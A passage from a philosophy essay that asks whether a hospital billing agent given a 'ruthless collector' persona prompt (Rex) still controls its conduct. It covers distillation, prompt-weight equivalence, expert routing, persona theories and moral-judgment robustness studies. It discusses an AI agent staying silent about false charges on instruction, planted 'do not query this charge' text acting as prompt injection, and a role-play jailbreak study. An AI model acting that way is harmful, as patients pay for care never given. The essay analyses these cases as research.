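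Changing "flag any charge you think is wrong" to "flag any charge that you think is wrong" changes the string s, so strictly speaking it creates a new configuration. Yet it looks absurd to say that one added word has replaced the mechanism. A defender of the view can cite Fischer's point that two processes may be of one kind without matching in every small detail, but she then has to say which prompts produce mechanisms of the same kind.

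She could group prompts by their effects. Fleig-Goldstein suggests something like this for cognitive strategies in general, which he says can be thought of as groups of psychological processes that produce the same behaviour. For prompts, the rule would be that s₁ and s₂ give the same mechanism if the agent acts alike under both for every r. But if a rewording changed the agent's choice from silence to speech on a single bill, the rule would count that as a new mechanism. Rewording does sometimes change a model's moral choices, as measurements in a later section show. If an agent's honesty depended on the word "that" in its prompt, this would never count against it, because each version of the prompt would be tested separately.

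Grouping prompts by the behavior they specify seems better. Every paraphrase of the Rex prompt would then belong to the same kind of mechanism, and a tester would run the agent under many of them. If the flag appears under some phrasings but not others, that is evidence that the mechanism tracks reasons badly. The drawback is that somebody has to judge when two prompts specify the same behavior, and there is no sharp line between "ruthless collector" and "firm collector".

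The configuration view also goes wrong if we take "system prompt" too literally. If a tester holds all of s fixed, they can't test how the agent responds to learning that a nurse checks every bill, because that sentence is in the system prompt. And a user's demand for toughness counts as a fact about the case if all of r can vary. The view is more plausible if the tester fixes the settings and varies the facts, wherever each appears. But it then depends on the distinction between setting changes and reason changes, and has the same hard cases.

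### Moving a prompt into the weights

Both views assume that weights and text are separate, but engineers can move an instruction from the prompt into the weights with a technique called context distillation. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced it partly because a prompt takes up space in the context every time the model runs.

Simply training the model on the text of the prompt would do something else. It would make the model expect more text like the prompt, whereas the aim is to change what the model writes *given* the prompt. So the engineers take a copy of the model, with weights φ, and train it without the prompt to match what the original does with it. With the symbols of the billing example, the quantity to minimise, in the form that *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) gives, is

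L(φ) = average over r of D_KL( P_θ(y | s, r) ‖ P_φ(y | r) )

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), the teacher and the student start with the same parameters, so at first they differ only in the text they see.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic used the method on an early assistant. Researchers put a prompt designed to elicit helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in front of a large body of text, half from the pretraining data and half from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. They recorded the 50 most probable next tokens at each point, then trained models to reproduce those probabilities without the prompt. Part of the pleasant character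 that now seems to belong to a model's weights therefore came from a system prompt.

Suppose the hospital distils prompt C into new weights φ for Rex and deletes the prompt. If the training works perfectly, φ with no system prompt handles every bill exactly as θ did under C, so the same patients pay the same false charges.

On the weights-only view, the silence now comes from a different mechanism, and the verdict may change as well. The old weights passed the test because they flag the charge under prompt A. The new weights may fail it, since φ with prompt A should act roughly as θ would with C and A together. But it is hard to believe that an agent could lose its control over a bill because the hospital moved an instruction from one file to another. The configuration view handles this case better. Although the configuration has formally changed, the tester finds the same conduct across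 the same range of bills, so she reaches the same verdict.

A defender of the weights-only view could object that distillation never works perfectly, and the evidence bears this out. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, developed a version in which the student writes its own answers and training corrects them token by token:

L(φ) = average over r, and over y drawn from P_φ(y | r), of (1/|y|) Σ_t D_KL( P_φ(· | r, y_<t) ‖ P_θ(· | s, r, y_<t) )

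Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and y_<t is the part of it written so far. The two distributions have also changed places. This pushes the student towards answers to which the teacher assigns high probability, rather than towards spreading its own probability over everything the teacher might write.

Ye and colleagues tested the method on system prompts for answering medical questions and for detecting harmful posts. On the medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.4 per cent with no prompt, 72.2 with the prompt and 76.7 after distillation. On the safety task, the smaller Llama-3.2-3B scored 30.7 with no prompt, 69.5 with the prompt and 83.1 after distillation. If distillation had only moved the prompt's effect into the weights, each model would have scored the same after distillation as it did with the prompt. Ye and colleagues note, about similar gains in a related experiment,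 that the student also sees training data that the original model never saw. This probably explains some of the difference here too.

Training a prompt into the weights can also change other behavior. When the safety prompt was distilled by the older method, the student model ended up about four points worse on medical questions than a student trained by the new one. Deleting a prompt undoes its effects, but distilling Rex into the weights might also change how a hospital's agent answers patients' questions.

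So φ is not an exact copy of θ under C, and a real Rex trained into the weights might handle some bills differently. But I don't need an exact copy to raise a problem for the weights-only view.

A close one is enough, because a small difference in how two agents treat their bills can't justify saying that only one of them has any control.

### A weight change for every context

A mathematical result from Google Research seems to go further and remove the distinction between weights and text. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that whatever effect a stretch of context has on a model's next output, some change to the weights would have the same effect with that stretch removed.

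Most language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of two-stage blocks. The attention stage gathers information from the rest of the context into a vector, or list of numbers, for the current token. A feed-forward network then processes this vector, first multiplying it by a weight matrix, U. Only the attention stage uses the rest of the context, so the prompt affects the feed-forward network only by changing this vector.

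Let a be that vector without the prompt and a* the vector with it. The network computes Ua* when the prompt is there. To get the same result from a alone, add to U the matrix

ΔU = U(a* − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖² is its squared length. Multiplying out shows why this works:

(U + ΔU)a = Ua + U(a* − a) = Ua*

As an example with single numbers, let U = 2, a = 3 and a* = 5. With the prompt, the network computes 2 × 5 = 10. The formula gives ΔU = 2 × 2 × 3 / 9 = 4/3, so the new weight is 2 + 4/3 = 10/3. Without the prompt, the network then computes 10/3 × 3 = 10.

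The change has rank one, meaning it affects the matrix's output along only one input direction, and it is the smallest change that produces the match. The proof assumes that a is not zero. Real blocks also carry the vector around the feed-forward network and add it back at the end, so they need a second correction there, and a deep model needs corrections at every layer. Dherin and colleagues tested the full version on a ten-layer transformer trained on simple regression problems. The outputs with and without the context agreed to about one part in a million.

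*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to current model designs such as those of Gemma and Llama. In one test, the researchers prompted Gemma 3 to give a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot, which is a small persona. With standard 32-bit arithmetic, the altered model wrote the same forecast, token for token, without the prompt. With lower-precision arithmetic, agreement fell to 87.5 per cent until they used a more stable form of the correction.

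Having an equivalent weight change is not enough to make the system prompt part of the mechanism. The theorem holds for *any* stretch of context, including the treatment record, so the same reasoning would make the record part of the mechanism too, and the tester would again have nothing left to vary.

The equivalence is also much shorter-lived than distillation, because the required weights change with each token. For a second token with a = 1 and a* = 2, the correction is 2 and the new weight is 4, whereas the first token needed a weight of 10/3. Someone would have to compute new weights for every token, after first running the model with the prompt to find a*. The model does not make these weight changes itself. Dherin and colleagues say that the altered computation never happens on the hardware, and Goldwaser and colleagues add that infinitely many other weight changes would give the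 same output.

The theorem weakens the argument that a system prompt can't belong to the mechanism because it is only input. The split between θ and c reflects how engineers store and run the model, and the same outputs are compatible with other splits. But the theorem doesn't identify a better split.

Perhaps a *fixed* weight change would. A setting such as "be ruthless" applies to every bill, so one permanent correction might capture it, whereas the facts of a case differ from bill to bill. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, looked for such corrections by finding the one that best fits many examples at once. Using a small Gemma model, they compared the original with its instruction against the corrected model without it:

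| Task or content of the prompt | Original model with prompt | Corrected model without prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translate French into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Name the country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Dictionary of 4 invented entries | 100% | 100% |
| Dictionary of 32 invented entries | 100% | 91% |

How easily a text compresses into the weights seems to depend more on the task and the method than on whether the text gives a reason or a setting. A fixed correction captured a short list of new facts perfectly but lost much of the effect of a plain instruction to name capitals. The dictionary results also got much worse when the questions used a different template from the one used to compute the correction.

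### Text that selects the weights

The weights-only view has a further difficulty with models that run only part of θ at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, many blocks contain a set of alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two such models, the larger with 128 experts in each of these blocks and the smaller with 32. For each token, the router scores all the block's experts, runs the top four, and weights their outputs by their scores.

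The router's choice of experts depends on the surrounding text as well as on the token. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) compared the experts that the smaller OpenAI model used for the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a coding context. The two sets overlapped heavily in the first layers and less in the later ones. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a larger effect in a different model, where 86 per cent of the experts for "bank" changed between a passage about rivers and one about finance.

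If a change of topic can do this, a change from prompt A to prompt C may well bring different parameters into play on the same treatment record. The file on disk would then be the same under both prompts, but the process that produced the bill would use only partly the same weights, and Fischer and Ravizza's test concerns the process.

A defender of the weights-only view can reply that the router is part of θ, so the mechanism is the whole system. That is fair, but the agent's mechanism then includes parts that didn't run. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) compared a frozen model's routing with other routes that needed the same amount of computing, and scored each route by the probability it gave to the next token in a correct piece of reasoning. The router selected good routes where the model was confident, but on the difficult tokens that decide hard problems, there were regularly better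 routes that it didn't select. So a frozen model, like Fischer's man under hypnosis, can contain the means to get a step right while the process that runs gets it wrong.

Still, we shouldn't identify the mechanism with the experts that ran. Changing "not given" to "given" in the treatment record may also change the route, so a tester who had to hold the route fixed might be unable to change the record. Using different experts also doesn't necessarily mean using a different kind of reasoning. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* argues that routing reflects how similar the model's internal states are, and not necessarily specialization by subject, so two routes may differ only because the wording differs.

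### Which text has the authority to instruct

A calculator's designers separate its procedure from its input, and developers now try to train a similar separation into language models. OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy set out in its Model Spec, a public document on how the models should behave. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the company that deploys the model, then the user's. Text in a tool result has no authority of its own, so the model should treat any command in it as information.

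This distinction seems to work for the billing agent. The system prompt has the authority to instruct the agent, so it would count as a setting. The treatment record would count as input because it has no such authority, even if someone had typed "do not query this charge" into it. The developer set this boundary before the tester arrived, so she wouldn't be choosing it to suit the verdict she wants.

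I doubt that the hierarchy settles the matter, because it ranks instructions by who gives them and has several levels, while the test needs a single dividing line. A user's "be as tough as you can" has some authority, though less than the hospital's prompt, and the ranking doesn't determine whether it belongs with the settings. Also, a sentence doesn't become an instruction just because it appears in a message that has authority. For example, "a nurse checks every bill" is still a statement of fact when the hospital puts it in the system prompt.

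Training may also fail to enforce this boundary. Fleig-Goldstein cites the philosopher Raphaël Millière's criticism that the usual methods produce only "shallow alignment", which reinforces surface habits and leaves models open to prompt injection, where planted text exploits conflicts between the norms they have learned. If "do not query this charge" in the treatment record does stop the agent from querying the charge, then the text worked as a setting, whatever the developer intended, because Fischer and Ravizza ask about the process that actually led to the act.

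A deeper problem is that the hierarchy supports the rival view about equally well. Training gives θ a tendency to do what the deploying company asks, within limits. That tendency is the same under A and C, so on this reading the two prompts are different instructions to the same mechanism.

Even so, the reading doesn't let us count the agent under C as reactive as easily as the weights-only view did. If the mechanism is a tendency to obey, flagging a charge under A, where nobody has told the agent to be ruthless, shows little about whether it would ever put a patient's interests above an order. To find that out, a tester has to leave the order in place and strengthen the reasons against it. She can raise the false charge from $40 to $4,000, or add a letter showing that the patient will lose her home. Both views allow these changes because they alter the reasons without altering the system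 prompt. If Rex starts flagging charges, both views count the agent as reactive, so the choice between them matters only if he never does.

The hierarchy also helps in testing the effect of the sentence about the employer. A tester can put "your employer forbids questioning charges" in the system prompt for one set of runs and in a tool result, as an extract from the staff handbook, for another. Both sets give the agent the same fact, but the tool result should carry no authority to instruct it. If the agent goes silent much more often in the first set, the instruction is probably the main cause of the silence. If it goes silent equally often in both, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may be responding to the fact or obeying commands wherever they appear.

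## Whether a change of persona is a change of agent

So far, "the billing agent" has meant whatever sends the hospital's bills, regardless of its prompt. But prompt C gives the model a new name and character, so it would be natural to say that the hospital has replaced one agent with another. Similarly, if a ruthless clerk replaced a scrupulous one, we would not use the old clerk's record to judge what the new one was capable of.

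The argument that Rex is a different agent goes like this:

1. To find out whether an agent had guidance control of an act, a tester has to consider what that same agent would have done in other scenarios.
2. When a language model acts, the agent is the persona.
3. A new persona prompt yields a new persona.
4. So what the model does under another persona prompt says nothing about whether this agent had guidance control.

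If the argument is right, the trial under A tested a different agent. The hospital can then ignore everything it saw under A, and it no longer has to decide whether the system prompt is part of the mechanism.

### Characters and the network behind them

The second premise draws on an idea that a pseudonymous writer, Janus, set out in *Simulators* (2022). Janus noticed that GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, doesn't seem to pursue any goal across everything it writes, although the right prompt will make it behave as if it had one. Similarly, the same laws of physics apply to a person who wants to save a forest, a person who wants to cut it down and a rock, but the laws have no goals. On the simulator view, the network is like the laws and the characters are like the things that obey them, so if anyone sent the false bill, it was Rex and not θ.

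Jacob Andreas reached a similar view in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) by considering the training data. A model learns from text written by many people with conflicting beliefs and aims, so it has no single author to imitate. Inferring from a document's opening what its writer believed and wanted helps the model predict how the document continues. Andreas attributes the beliefs and goals to this inferred writer and holds that the network as a whole may have none.

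Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds speak of role play instead. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), they point out that the role may not be settled in advance. If you play twenty questions with a chatbot, it may claim to have thought of an object when the system need not have settled on one. If you give up and then regenerate the final reply several times, it may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier answers. The same could be true of Rex. The prompt calls him ruthless, but it may leave open whether he would keep charging a patient who is about to lose her home, so he could keep charging her in one run and stop in another.

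In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the idea to the assistants that companies build by post-training. They first consider a model trained only to predict text, as it continues a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The model can't continue the story well without some grasp of what David wants, so it is a little like an author. They argue that post-training refines one of the characters this author can write, called the Assistant. They think it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to David or the Assistant, even if it is doubtful to attribute them to the network. On this view the agent is a character, and Rex and the helper under prompt A look like two characters by one author.

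The philosopher David Chalmers counts agents differently. *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (Chalmers 2025) argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it believes it, whether or not it really does. Chalmers ties each quasi-agent to a conversation and its memory. Successive replies may come from computers in different cities, and sometimes from different models, but each reply continues the same conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains this with an online shopping cart, which is a single cart however many machines it runs on. On Chalmers's view, a conversation that starts with the helpful assistant and ends with Rex has one quasi-agent throughout.

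In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and largely sidesteps the interesting question of what we are interacting with. The complaint has some force for a theory of responsibility, because responses to the same reason can differ greatly between two parts of the same conversation.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which entity would have the mind if language models have minds at all, and they identify three serious candidates. The virtual instance is the model as it runs in a single conversation. The instance-persona is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, so a change of persona would bring in a new mind. The model-persona is the machinery in the model that generates behaviour whenever a given persona is active, in any conversation. If we suppose that Rex and the assistant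 are separate personas, we get different answers about the billing agent depending on whether we choose one of these candidates, and which one, or the model itself.

| What the agent is | Two separate runs under C | One run under A, one under C | A single conversation that turns from assistant into Rex |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Same agent | Same agent | Same agent |
| Virtual instance | Two agents | Two agents | Same agent |
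| Instance-persona | Two agents | Two agents | Two agents |
| Model-persona | Same agent | Two agents | Two agents |

The argument about Rex works only if the agent stays the same across two runs under C but changes when the hospital switches to A. Only the model-persona meets both conditions. If agents are virtual instances, the argument proves too much, because it rules out every other run under C as well as good conduct under A.

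Beckmann and Butlin argue for the model-persona using a character called Aura. Chalmers receives emails from people who believe that their long conversations with a chatbot have brought out a conscious being, and he calls such beings "Aura". Suppose a user grows attached to Aura, loses her account, and then coaxes the same model back into the same character. Beckmann and Butlin think it natural to say that the user has, to some extent, got Aura back. But no memory connects the two conversations. If there were a single Rex across conversations, he would be sending thousands of bills at once, and no part of him could know what the rest was doing. One part might believe something that another part disbelieved.

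Beckmann and Butlin accept that minds of this kind would be alien, and they don't choose between the candidates. They also allow that there may be no single correct way of counting, since Jones and colleagues have argued that people can count language models at different levels in different contexts.

### Testing somebody else

Fischer and Ravizza's scenarios involve the same person as the actual case, and nobody questions whether Jones would still be Jones if he had a better reason to stay at home. Such scenarios can be run on a language model, but each run is a new conversation. If agents are virtual instances, each run therefore tests a different agent from the one that sent the false bill.

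Her runs are still useful. She wants to know what the original run would have produced if the treatment record had been different. A second run with the same weights and the same prompt, except for one altered line, is excellent evidence about that, whether or not it counts as another agent. Similarly, if one wine glass from a box of six shatters when dropped, that is evidence that the other five would too.

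So the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, which show at most that conduct under A isn't Rex's conduct. That conduct could still be evidence about what Rex would do, as the broken glass is evidence about the other glasses. How good the evidence is depends on how much the processes behind the two runs have in common. We know that the glasses share the material that makes them break, but nobody knows in advance whether the runs under prompts A and C share what produces their conduct.

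Having the same agent doesn't guarantee the same mechanism, either. Beckmann and Butlin discuss Phineas Gage, the railway worker who survived when an iron rod passed through the front of his brain. Gage had been responsible and mild-mannered, and he became impulsive and irreverent. People who knew him said he was "no longer Gage", but the standard view is that one man lived through the accident and changed. Suppose he insults someone the following year. It would be unfair to cite his patience before the accident as proof that he could have held his tongue. He is the same man, but he may now reach decisions differently, and Fischer and Ravizza's test concerns how he reached this one. Similarly, Max is the same driver drunk or sober, but he may reach decisions differently when he is drunk.

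Therefore, even if the hospital showed that Rex and the assistant are a single agent, it might still have no right to rely on the trial under A. The number of agents matters more for deciding who would deserve blame than for deciding whether the process behind the bill was responsive.

### An assistant playing Rex

When an actor playing a pickpocket lifts another actor's wallet on stage, only the character has stolen anything, but if he takes a real wallet from someone in the front row, he can't blame the character. The patient's bill is also real, and the agent under prompt C may be the ordinary assistant, playing Rex and sending out real bills as part of the performance. The model would then be expressing Rex's persona while the assistant persona chose what to do, and evidence about the assistant would be evidence about the right agent after all.

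Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about what, if anything, lies behind a character. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent that plays the character while pursuing its own goals. At the other, the network is like an engine running a simulation, and only the simulated characters are agents. In intermediate views, a fairly simple mechanism might select which character appears, or one humanlike persona might be acting as another. They divide such actors into faithful ones, who set their own goals aside while in character, and unfaithful ones, who distort the performance to serve their own goals, such as an actor playing Hamlet who interrupts the play to call for higher pay for actors.

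We can predict what an AI system does without considering whether an actor is behind the persona, provided the actor would faithfully do whatever the character would do, but the actor's presence matters a great deal for responsibility. An actor who faithfully plays a ruthless debt collector while real patients pay has decided to continue playing the part, and we can ask whether he would have stopped for a good enough reason.

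Some evidence suggests that the assistant's preferences persist when the model writes another speaker's words. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin toss decides whether the assistant will work out the probability of a dice roll or write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. They cut the message off just before the result and had the model finish it. It wrote the result that led to the dice problem, which the assistant would prefer, 88 per cent of the time, and the other result 1 per cent of the time. The same bias appeared across many variants, whereas the model before post-training typically gave each result a probability of around 50 per cent.

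Other behaviour counts against the view that an actor is always present. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it treated the sentence as part of a programming file and continued the file instead of writing a poem. They think such observations do little to settle which view is right. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, a response to their work, also leaves open how much of a model's behaviour its persona explains.

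The same conduct can come from a character or from someone playing one. Marks and colleagues point out that if you praise a child for bullying, she learns to be a bully, but if you praise her for playing a bully in the school play, she learns to act. They use this comparison to explain why models trained to write insecure code can become malicious in unrelated conversations, but not if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. The code is much the same in both cases, but writing it unasked suggests malice, while writing it on request suggests only obedience. The billing agent's silence is ambiguous in the same way, since it might come from Rex's ruthlessness or from the assistant's willingness to do as the hospital says.

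One way to test whether the assistant is playing a persona, as an actor plays a role, is to give it a reason to break character. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Berczi and Kim in which the assistant still refused harmful requests while playing Voldemort, but the model complied when the researchers induced the character more deeply. The hospital's tester could ask Rex for something unrelated to billing that the ordinary assistant would certainly refuse. If the model drops Rex's voice and declines, the assistant is evidently still at work, and it was apparently prepared to let the false charge through while in character. If Rex complies, the result is harder to interpret, because there may be no assistant playing Rex, or there may be one that is willing to go further than anyone expected.

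We can also ask whether supposing an actor improves our predictions. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, describe two people playing Dungeons & Dragons, a game in which players speak and act for invented characters. Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen, and Callum plays a bard who answers every question with a treatise on the meaning of life. Attributing beliefs and desires to the Queen helps to predict what will happen in the game. But Keeling and Street count two minds at the table rather than four, because the minds of the players explain everything more simply and robustly. (If Roberta has a bus to catch, the Queen will shortly retire for the night.)

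Keeling and Street reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that the character in a chatbot conversation plausibly has a mind, because we can't predict the conversation efficiently without attributing one to it. They also reject the idea that the model has a mind and the character is merely a role it plays. Their argument depends on the theory that anything predictable in this way has beliefs and desires, which they don't try to prove.

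Their standard is useful in Rex's case even if their verdict is wrong. If we predict Rex's conduct best by supposing that an assistant with limits he lacks is behind him, that favours treating the assistant as the agent. If the supposition never improves a prediction, we have no reason to posit an agent besides Rex.

However, Keeling and Street locate the character in the exchange between a user and a model, each of which is modelling the other. A billing agent often processes accounts with no patient in the conversation. On Keeling and Street's view, it isn't clear that Rex would exist until someone wrote in.

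Other philosophers doubt that characters are agents of any kind. According to Keeling and Street, Jonathan Birch thinks the impression of one companion throughout a conversation is an illusion, because each step is a separate piece of processing. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) treats our dealings with chatbots as make-believe. If that is right, "Rex kept quiet about the charge" is presumably true only in the way that "Hamlet killed Polonius" is true, and a fictional collector can't control a real bill. The second premise would then be false, but the hospital could still test the real process that produced the bill.

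### What a persona prompt changes

Prompts often change how a model sounds without changing its character. A hospital might tell the assistant to keep its answers to two sentences, or to call itself Rex, and the agent might still flag the same charges. If every such instruction created a new agent, a clerk would become a different person each time she changed her voice to answer the phone.

The argument is tempting partly because "persona" has a broad sense and a narrow one. In the broad sense, a persona is whatever character the outputs express in a given context. Beckmann and Butlin use the word only for a stable set of dispositions, with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits, that an observer can recognise in other conversations. They call a shallower performance a role, so a model can play Charles Darwin without having a Darwin persona in the narrow sense. They find partial evidence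 for only three personas: the helpful assistant, Aura, and an "evil" character that appears when researchers train a model on narrow kinds of bad behaviour.

In the broad sense, the third premise is true of almost any persona prompt, but the second is hard to believe, because it would count every tone of voice as a separate agent. In the narrow sense, the second premise is more plausible, but the third is often false, because many persona prompts only give the assistant a role to play. Rex might be such a role, or prompt C might bring out the evil persona. We can't tell which from the prompt's wording, so the hospital would have to see how Rex behaves when the subject isn't money.

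Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's proposal fits the first possibility. As Beckmann and Butlin report it, each instance of a chatbot tends to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also has whatever goals the prompt supplies. Rex would then be a familiar agent with an extra goal, and we could ask how a patient's interests weigh against that goal. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the proposal doesn't cover every case, because users can reach Aura without giving explicit instructions.

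Aura also shows that a persona can change when the system prompt doesn't. In one experiment that Beckmann and Butlin describe, researchers used a scripted conversation to repeatedly ask a model to attend to its own experience, and the model gradually shifted from acting as an assistant to claiming that it was conscious. Other researchers got models to adopt the evil persona by filling the conversation with risky financial advice or facts about Hitler, and found it difficult to steer them back.

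Prompt A therefore can't guarantee that the hospital's model will still be acting as the helpful assistant at the hundredth message. If agents are personas, a hospital that tries only short exchanges may never test the agent that handles a long and bitter dispute.

When the persona changes partway through, the new one has access to everything in the conversation so far. Beckmann and Butlin count this against the idea that a new mind has begun, since that mind would start out already connected to another's mental life. If Rex were a new mind, he could also, oddly, claim that he wasn't there when the assistant looked up the patient's treatment, even though he knows from that lookup that the patient never had it.

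### The agent as he actually was

Since it is so hard to say which mechanism was at work, it might seem better to talk only about agents. Carl Ginet suggested this in a reply to Fischer and Ravizza. He would ask whether "the agent as he actually was" would have recognised and acted on a suitable pattern of reasons to do otherwise.

The proposal deals neatly with Frankfurt cases. While playing the banjo, Zappa was disposed to switch to guitar if Hendrix asked him to, and only an intervention by the demon would have changed that. Ginet counts all the dispositions Zappa actually had and ignores those he would have had after an intervention. We can therefore say that Zappa himself was responsive, without mentioning a mechanism.

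Fischer thinks such cases resemble puzzles about ordinary properties such as solubility, in which the conditions that should reveal an object's disposition would instead change it. For example, salt is soluble even if a chemist is ready to coat it in wax whenever it comes near water.

Fischer calls Ginet's proposal "subtle and suggestive" and says he is open to it. He does not claim to refute it, but he suspects that the old problem will come back. To apply the proposal, we need to tell the actual agent apart from the versions of him in other scenarios. We then need to know what kind of thing "the agent as he actually was" refers to, and there may be as many answers as there were for mechanisms.

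On Ginet's proposal, the tester should consider the dispositions the billing agent had when it sent the false bill, with the Rex prompt in its context, and not those it would have had under A. But under C the agent may well have been disposed to go back to being the ordinary assistant, and flag the charge, if a message told it to drop the act. If that counts as responsiveness, the agent passes almost as easily as it did when the mechanism was the weights alone. It seems right to reply that it doesn't count, because an order to drop the act changes the setting and gives nobody a reason to question the bill. That reply depends on the distinction between reasons and settings, though, and considering the agent as it actually was adds little to it.

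Fischer's worry is easiest to see when a model drops its persona. Suppose the tester leaves the Rex prompt in place and strengthens the reasons against sending the bill until the model stops speaking as Rex and flags the charge. If the agent was an assistant playing Rex, it has acted on a moral reason. If the agent was Rex, then a different agent replaced him and flagged the charge, and Rex never responded to the reasons. Both descriptions fit the agent in the actual case. Fred's escape from the fire raised the same difficulty about his mechanism.

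It seems better here to describe the system as an assistant playing Rex, because the patient's situation ended the performance. A system that reliably abandons a role when the moral reasons against it are strong enough is responsive to those reasons, whatever we call its parts. The case would be different if a meaningless trigger word had ended the role, because the moral reasons would then have had no part in activating the agent or mechanism that raised the flag.

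Some later theorists have nevertheless preferred agents to mechanisms. In *Reasons-Responsiveness, Agents, and Mechanisms* (2013), Michael McKenna argues for an agent-based theory and tries to show that it can handle Frankfurt cases. David Brink and Dana Nelkin, in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* (2013), ask whether a wrongdoer had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. Such an opportunity requires the capacity to recognise reasons and act on them, and circumstances that let her use that capacity.

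On theories like these, a clerk's honesty on other days is evidence about what she could have done on the day she kept quiet, because she doesn't normally lose her capacity for honesty when her manager tells her to be tough. If the agent under C is the assistant, its honest conduct under A should likewise count as evidence, unless the Rex prompt interferes with the capacity itself. If the agent is Rex, he has no conduct at other times to use as evidence. The second premise is therefore more urgent for an agent-based theory, because we have to know who the agent is before we can ask what it was capable of. A test of the mechanism can at least start with the process that produced the bill and leave the number of agents for later.

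### Several personalities in one body

The closest human parallel is probably dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder. People with this condition have two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory that ordinary forgetting doesn't explain. Courts have sometimes had to decide how the law applies when one personality commits a crime.

In *State v. Grimsley*, an Ohio case from 1982, a woman charged with drunk driving said that another personality, Jennifer, had been driving. The appeal court held that only one person had driven the car, and that her responsibility depended on whether the personality in control was conscious and acting of her own volition. The legal scholar Elyn Saks argued instead, in *Jekyll on Trial* (1997), that people with multiple personality disorder should generally not be held responsible for their crimes, partly because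 punishment would also fall on personalities who had no part in them.

The Ohio court's reasoning fits the billing agent's case better than the argument that Rex is a different agent does. The court treated the defendant as one person but considered the state of the personality in control at the time. The hospital could likewise treat Rex and the assistant as one agent and still insist on testing that agent as Rex.

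But a change of persona isn't much like the disorder in other respects. A person with the disorder may remember only part of what happened under another personality. When a model changes persona within a conversation, the new persona has the full text. When the hospital runs A and C in separate conversations, neither has any trace of the other. Human personalities also have to share one body, whereas Rex and the assistant can work on thousands of accounts at once. And someone at the hospital may have written Rex in an afternoon, which makes it less obvious who should be held responsible for what he does.

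Saks's worry about punishing innocent personalities is also much weaker here. A court could not have imprisoned Jennifer without imprisoning Ms Grimsley too, but the hospital can delete prompt C and keep the assistant.

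## How far moral decisions change with prompt and persona

The hospital still has to find out how much the prompt changes what the model does, whether Rex and the assistant are one agent or two. Researchers have measured this for many models by varying the wording of a moral problem, the facts in it, or the model's persona. If the billing agent flags a charge because the patient never had the treatment, its decision should change when the treatment record changes and stay the same when somebody rewords the prompt. Whether the decision should change with the persona is disputed.

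### Changes of wording

Much of this research borrows from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In 2024, Takemoto gave such cases to language models and reported that most models chose to spare humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's experiment on Llama-2-7B-chat with 50,000 scenarios and got almost identical results. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of the model's preferences reversed, because it had been choosing mostly by label. Takemoto's program had put some features under one label far more often than the other (old people about three times as often under "Case 1"), so a preference for "Case 1" looked like a preference for saving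 old people.

After correcting the imbalance, Oh and Demberg tested four open models with 16 forms of the same question, varying details such as the order of the two cases and the punctuation between sections. The most consistent model, Llama-3.1-70B, gave the same answer under all 16 forms in only 12.61 per cent of scenarios, and the other three did so in 0 to 1.28 per cent. Requiring the same answer all 16 times is a strict test, and a single rewording with the "Case" labels changed about 16 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's answers on average. But swapping the two cases changed 78 per cent of Mistral-7B's answers.

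Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capacity to reason morally about dilemmas. Accuracy stayed high across the rewordings when the choice was simply between killing people and sparing them, so the models could follow the instructions but had trouble when values conflicted. Billing for a treatment that nobody gave seems closer to that simple choice than to a dilemma, at least until someone prompts the agent to be ruthless.

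*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B on 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, flipped 7.5 per cent of verdicts. That is about what repetition alone would produce, since running the same prompt again changed the verdict in 4 to 13 per cent of cases. Retelling a story from a different point of view flipped 24.3 per cent.

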